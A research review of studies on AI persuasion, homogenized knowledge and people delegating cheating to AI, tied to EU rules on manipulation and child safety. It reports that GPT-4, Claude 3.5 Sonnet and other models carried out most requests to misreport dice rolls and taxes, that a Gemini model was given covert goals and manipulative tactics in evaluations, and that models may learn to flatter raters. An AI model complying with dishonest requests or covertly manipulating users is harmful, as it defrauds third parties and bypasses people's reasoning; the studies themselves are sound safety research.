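The risks come from many people relying on a few models. People who get answers from a chatbot have less reason to write for Wikipedia or Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Company-owned systems would then replace open knowledge that anyone can correct. And because models learn from what is online, their answers may leave out minority views. Readers could then mistake a common opinion for a unanimous one, and people who disagree might keep quiet because they think they are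 alone.

The risk that everyone will get the same answer seems to conflict with hypercustomization, in which answers are tailored to each user. Burton, Lopez-Lopez and Brinkmann co-wrote both papers. The two worries are compatible if models' answers differ mainly in which user's views they support. A chatbot can tell two users who disagree about vaccines that each is right, while drawing on the same limited stock of arguments and sources for both. Neither paper measures how far either process has gone, and Burton and colleagues say more research is needed on how to avoid homogenized knowledge. They want developers to disclose the sources of their training data and accept external audits and monitoring.

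### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports the two centers' largest joint set of experiments, 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants in all. The studies tested whether people cheat more when they instruct a machine to do it for them, rather than whether machines can persuade people. Zoe Rahwan is the only ARC author. Iyad Rahwan and four others are at CHM, and Nils Köbis worked there before moving to the University of Duisburg-Essen. Jean-François Bonnefon is at the Toulouse School of Economics.

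The first two studies used a standard test of honesty. Participants saw ten die rolls, reported the results, and earned one cent for each point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and a report of ten sixes earned 60.

One group reported the rolls themselves, and the others instructed a machine to do it. In the rule-based version, participants specified which number the machine should report for each possible roll. In the supervised learning version, they chose whether to train it on example reports that were honest, somewhat inflated or all sixes. In the goal-based version, they set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The first study had 597 participants, who could not choose whether to delegate. The second had 801, and those in the machine groups could report the rolls themselves instead. About half did, and the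 table excludes them.

| Who or what reported the rolls | Honest participants | 95% interval, first study | 95% interval, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participants themselves | 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| A machine with explicit rules | about 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| A machine trained on chosen examples | about 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| A machine with a goal set on a dial | about 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

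People cheated more when they had to spell out less. Köbis and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that vague instructions let people profit from a lie without having to see themselves as liars. But they had not expected honesty to drop to 75% with explicit rules, where participants had to enter every false number themselves. Vagueness therefore cannot be the only reason people cheat more through a machine.

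The 15% honesty rate for the dial is less bad than it looks, because only one of the seven positions counted as honest and people who set the dial at random would have been honest 14% of the time. Random choice does not explain the whole pattern, since it would have put about a sixth of the cheaters at maximum profit, whereas the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* gives the share as between a third and a half. The main results also held when the researchers analyzed the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories.

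The results were different in the third study, which used ordinary language, as people now mostly do when they instruct AI. Its 390 participants wrote instructions for a language model and for another person. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and participants did not ask the machine to cheat more than they asked the person to. But GPT-4 carried out 93% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, while human agents carried out 42%, even though the humans earned more if they did as the writer wanted. The agents did not know whether the writer had meant the instructions for a person or a machine.

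A fourth study replaced the dice task with tax reporting. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, on which they owed a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. This time they requested somewhat more cheating from the machine, telling it to declare 82.9% of their income on average, against 85.0% for a human agent. GPT-4 complied with 61% of the requests to declare nothing, and human agents with 26%.

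Köbis and colleagues then tried to stop four models from cheating: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Without an added safeguard, Llama carried out 79% of the full-cheating requests in the die-roll task, and the others 98%. The researchers added a general reminder about honesty, a reminder that misreporting die rolls is dishonest, or a ban on misreporting them. They put each message either in the hidden instructions that a developer controls or at the end of the user's request.

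The ban at the end of the user's request worked best in both tasks. In the dice task, it was the only message that kept full cheating from being the most common response of any of the four models. But nobody who wants a machine to cheat would add such a ban, and developers cannot write one for every possible task. Newer models may also behave differently, as all four date from 2024 or earlier. They may not be safer, though, since GPT-4 was the oldest of the four and responded best to the reminders.

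The experiments add to ARC's work on autonomy a case in which people give up control because it suits them. Kozyreva and colleagues had counted a sense of authorship as part of autonomy and were concerned about hidden influence that takes it away. A person who turns a dial to "maximize profit" benefits from a lie while leaving its authorship to the machine. Zoe Rahwan describes this as a "convenient moral distance between people and their actions". In her research report *AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (2025), she suggests strengthening people's moral autonomy as a remedy.

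The same distance could make misinformation easier to commission. Köbis and colleagues mention a commercial tool that wrote reviews containing specific false claims when its users gave it only vague guidance. A campaign that asks a model for the most persuasive message possible might likewise get false claims without requesting them.

Köbis and colleagues recommend against interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance of what the machine will do. They also recommend always giving people the option of doing a task themselves, perhaps as the default. Many people might choose that option. After trying both delegating and doing the task themselves, 74% of participants in the dice and tax studies said they would rather do such a task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated.

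## Use of the research in AI governance

There is little evidence that policy or safety documents cite the work from Berlin and Bristol. The researchers' roles advising public bodies are easier to document than any effect those roles had on policy. The findings have clear implications for EU rules on manipulation, labels and political targeting, whether or not their drafters used the research.

### Citations in safety research

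Google DeepMind tests its models for manipulation before release. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) explains the tests behind the results in Gemini 3 Pro's model card, the public summary of the model's abilities and risks. The paper cites no work by Hertwig, Herzog, Kozyreva, Lorenz-Spreen, Lewandowsky, Simchon, Burton, Abels or Iyad Rahwan.

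On personalization, the paper instead cites conflicting results from Matz and colleagues and from the *Science* experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. It suggests that the results may differ because the two teams defined and implemented personalization differently. The Bristol experiments would have been relevant, but leaving them out does not affect DeepMind's results, because its experiments did not test personalized messages.

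An earlier DeepMind paper has a looser connection to ARC. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) cites a 2007 book by Gerd Gigerenzer, a former director at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The citation supports the claim that intuition and experience can lead to better decisions than complex analysis under uncertainty. Hertwig's research belongs to the same tradition, but the book is about human judgment and predates language models by many years.

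The citation also points to a difficulty in the paper's definition of manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues call an AI's output manipulative if it exploits "cognitive biases and heuristics" or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making. Heuristics are rules of thumb, such as trusting a doctor over a stranger. If these rules often work well, a message that triggers one may lead to a good decision. The definition therefore depends heavily on its last condition, that the output is likely to damage decision-making.

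ARC's boosts are meant to improve the user's competence, whereas El-Sayed and colleagues mostly propose changes to the model, including filters that detect manipulative language and training that penalizes it. They acknowledge that when this training relies on human ratings, raters may not notice manipulation and may even reward a model for flattering them.

### Researchers as advisers

In 2020 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, published *Technology and Democracy*, a report on how online platforms influence political behavior, including through competition for attention and algorithms that select content. Lewandowsky was the lead author, and Hertwig, Kozyreva and Lorenz-Spreen were among his co-authors. The report is the clearest case of these researchers writing directly for a public body, but it appeared two years before ChatGPT.

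On September 17, 2026, the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, and five days later the Max Planck Institute for Human Development announced that ARC's expertise had contributed to the proposal. How it contributed is less clear. The Commission had consulted a panel of experts, but its *Special panel on child safety online* page lists nobody from ARC as a participant. The panel's co-chairs, Fegert and Melchior (2026), write in *Child safety online* that they also drew on many other meetings and experts. ARC's contribution could have come through one of those, through separate advice to the Commission, or through published research.

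The European Commission's proposed EU KIDS Act would require AI chatbots, games, app stores and social media to be suitable for children by design. According to the Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* page, it is meant to protect minors from "risky digital services and AI systems". Most news coverage focused on the rule that would bar children under 15 from opening their own accounts on certain social networks and video platforms, but the media-law researcher Stephan Dreyer points out in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that this age limit is only a small part of a draft with more than 40 articles.

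One aim of the proposed EU Kids Act is to prevent emotional dependence. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues' example of the companion chatbot and quantum therapy reflects a similar concern. However, their hypothetical patient was not a child, and the proposal would not give adults who use such companions the same protection.

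The KIDS Act is not yet law, because the European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on it. The technology researcher Michael Veale argues that it could force even harmless services to check users' ages and could endanger children in difficult families, as Meineck (2026) reports in *Vier unbequeme Fragen an den Kids Act*. Fegert and Melchior themselves report that most minors in countries with blanket bans on social media get around them, although some minors have gained time for sport and meeting friends.

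Iyad Rahwan's advisory work extends beyond persuasion. He sat on the study panel for the November 2026 report of AI100, a long-running Stanford project in which experts periodically assess the state of AI. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, the report's message is that AI has entered the mainstream and begun to reshape society. Rahwan's membership of the panel does not show that CHM's experiments influenced the report's conclusions.

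In 2025 Rahwan also advised the United Nations Development Programme on AI for human development, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Iyad Rahwan* page. He sits on a council that advises the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI and on a World Economic Forum council on human capital. These positions give him access to policy makers, but the titles alone do not show what he recommended or whether anyone acted on his advice.

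### What the EU prohibits as manipulation

Several EU laws deal with the kinds of influence that the Berlin and Bristol researchers study, so the findings are relevant to those laws whether or not the drafters knew of the research.

| EU rule | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Bans certain manipulative AI systems | In application since February 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Requires disclosure of chatbots, deepfakes and some AI-written text | Start date in the Act as adopted: August 2026 |
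| Digital Services Act, Article 26 | Requires platforms to identify ads and explain why a user sees them | In application since February 2024 |
| Regulation on political advertising | Requires labels and restricts targeting by personal data | In application since October 2025 |
| KIDS Act | Would set design duties for chatbots and other services used by minors | Proposed in September 2026 |

The AI Act's ban on manipulation is narrow. It applies to systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must have the aim or effect of seriously impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make one they otherwise would not have. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A parallel ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The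 Commission distinguishes both practices from lawful persuasion in guidelines published in 2025.

The political ads that ChatGPT rewrote for the Bristol experiments would almost certainly be legal under this article. Openness to experience is not a listed vulnerability, and the ads used no hidden signals. The rewriting changed how persuasive people found a message by a few hundredths of a point, which is far from showing that anyone made a harmful decision as a result.

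The companion chatbot is a harder case. If it led a real patient to give up an effective treatment, the harm would clearly be significant. But nobody had instructed it to promote unproven therapies, so it would be difficult to call its technique purposefully manipulative.

CETEP, a research center in Prague, wants to close this gap. In *Improving Existing EU Policy to Preserve Cognitive Agency* (2026), it argues that manipulation can result from systems that routinely maximize engagement or reinforce existing beliefs, even if no single answer is manipulative. The center proposes adding "careless influence" to the legal definition, meaning influence aimed at a goal without regard for whether it gives people reasons. This would fit the ARC researchers' concerns about hypercustomization better than the present wording, but it would be harder to enforce. A regulator would have to judge the cumulative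 effect of many private conversations and decide when ordinary agreeableness becomes careless.

The requirement of significant harm also creates a practical problem, because researchers cannot ethically cause serious harm to find out whether a chatbot is capable of it. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measured smaller effects in nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants discussed a policy, an investment or a health supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of steering them toward one option. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the same goal without the tactics and told it not to deceive. A control group read one-sided information cards.

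The model used more manipulative tactics when told to, but was often no more successful at changing beliefs or behavior. Appeals to fear or guilt correlated with less change, while maligning other people correlated with more. These correlations are exploratory because the researchers did not correct for the large number of comparisons. The model was most effective on finance and least effective on health, though the health control group saw unusually convincing cards.

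A regulator enforcing the AI Act cannot tell how much harm a chatbot does by counting the manipulative sentences in its transcripts. But tests of outcomes alone would miss failed attempts at manipulation, which Akbulut and colleagues consider harmful in themselves because they bypass a person's ability to reason. Kozyreva and colleagues take a similar view, that manipulation interferes with autonomy. Article 5 of the Act prohibits manipulation only when it causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

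### Labels and limits on targeting

Disclosure rules are easier to enforce because they apply whether or not anyone is harmed. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, people must be told that they are talking to an AI system unless this is obvious. Those who publish deepfakes must disclose them, as must those who publish AI-written text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A campaign that has ChatGPT rewrite an ad and a staff member approve the result may therefore not need to disclose that it used AI.

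The regulation on political advertising adds a label that identifies a political ad and its sponsor and shows whether the advertiser used targeting. Advertisers may use personal data to target political ads online only if the data came from the person concerned and that person explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. Even with consent, they may not target these ads through profiling based on sensitive data, such as political opinions or religion.

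The Bristol experiments are evidence against these rules if lawmakers expect a label to cancel the advantage of a targeted ad, because the pop-up warnings tested did not do so. Legal labels are often less conspicuous than those pop-ups, so there is little reason to expect them to do better.

The warnings may still have informed people. A reader can understand and believe a warning that an ad is targeted, yet find the ad's argument convincing. Knowing about the targeting may affect decisions the experiments did not measure, such as whether to change privacy settings, complain to a regulator or trust the party that paid for the ad.

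A label may also have moral value even when it has no effect on persuasion. Kozyreva and colleagues use a definition of manipulation that requires it to be covert. Someone who knows how an advertiser chose them and still agrees with the ad has a better claim to have made up their own mind. But this holds only if the person understands the label, and the 2021 experiments showed that a plain description of a targeted trait can be of little help. Some philosophers also deny that manipulation has to be hidden. If they are right, an ad that openly exploits a weakness is manipulative even when it is labelled.

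Other people can use a disclosure even if the person who sees the ad ignores it. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to keep public archives of the ads they show. A journalist or an opposing candidate can search an archive for contradictory promises made to different groups. Such promises were one of the original objections to microtargeting. The pop-up experiments could not detect this benefit because they measured only effects on people who saw the ad.

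The experiments are also weak evidence about labels that identify AI, because people wrote the ads and the warning was about targeting by personality. Readers could react differently to learning that a machine wrote a message than to learning that an advertiser had profiled them.

The consent rule avoids the weakness of warnings because it prevents targeted ads from reaching people who refuse consent. The 2019 survey suggests that many people might refuse, although their survey answers may not predict what they would click. Because of the rule, Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU before it took effect. Campaigns there could therefore no longer buy political ads on Facebook, the Meta platform whose ads the Bristol studies used.

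Labels and limits on targeting do little about a persuasive message that is the same for everyone, because such a message needs no personal data and therefore no consent to targeting. A voter who asks a chatbot about a candidate may not be seeing an advertisement. Proposals for outside testing of chatbots, such as the black-box tests that Abels and colleagues recommend, are more relevant to these conversations. CETEP calls for the EU to fund similar tests of social media, in which researchers create artificial user profiles and record what the platform shows to those profiles.

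Platforms can block the artificial accounts used in such tests, and the results go out of date when a system changes. But the tests can reveal what a disclosure rule misses. CETEP describes a study of TikTok in which minors still received highly personalized commercial content. The platform formally complied with the ban on profiling minors for ads because this content fell outside the legal definition of advertising.
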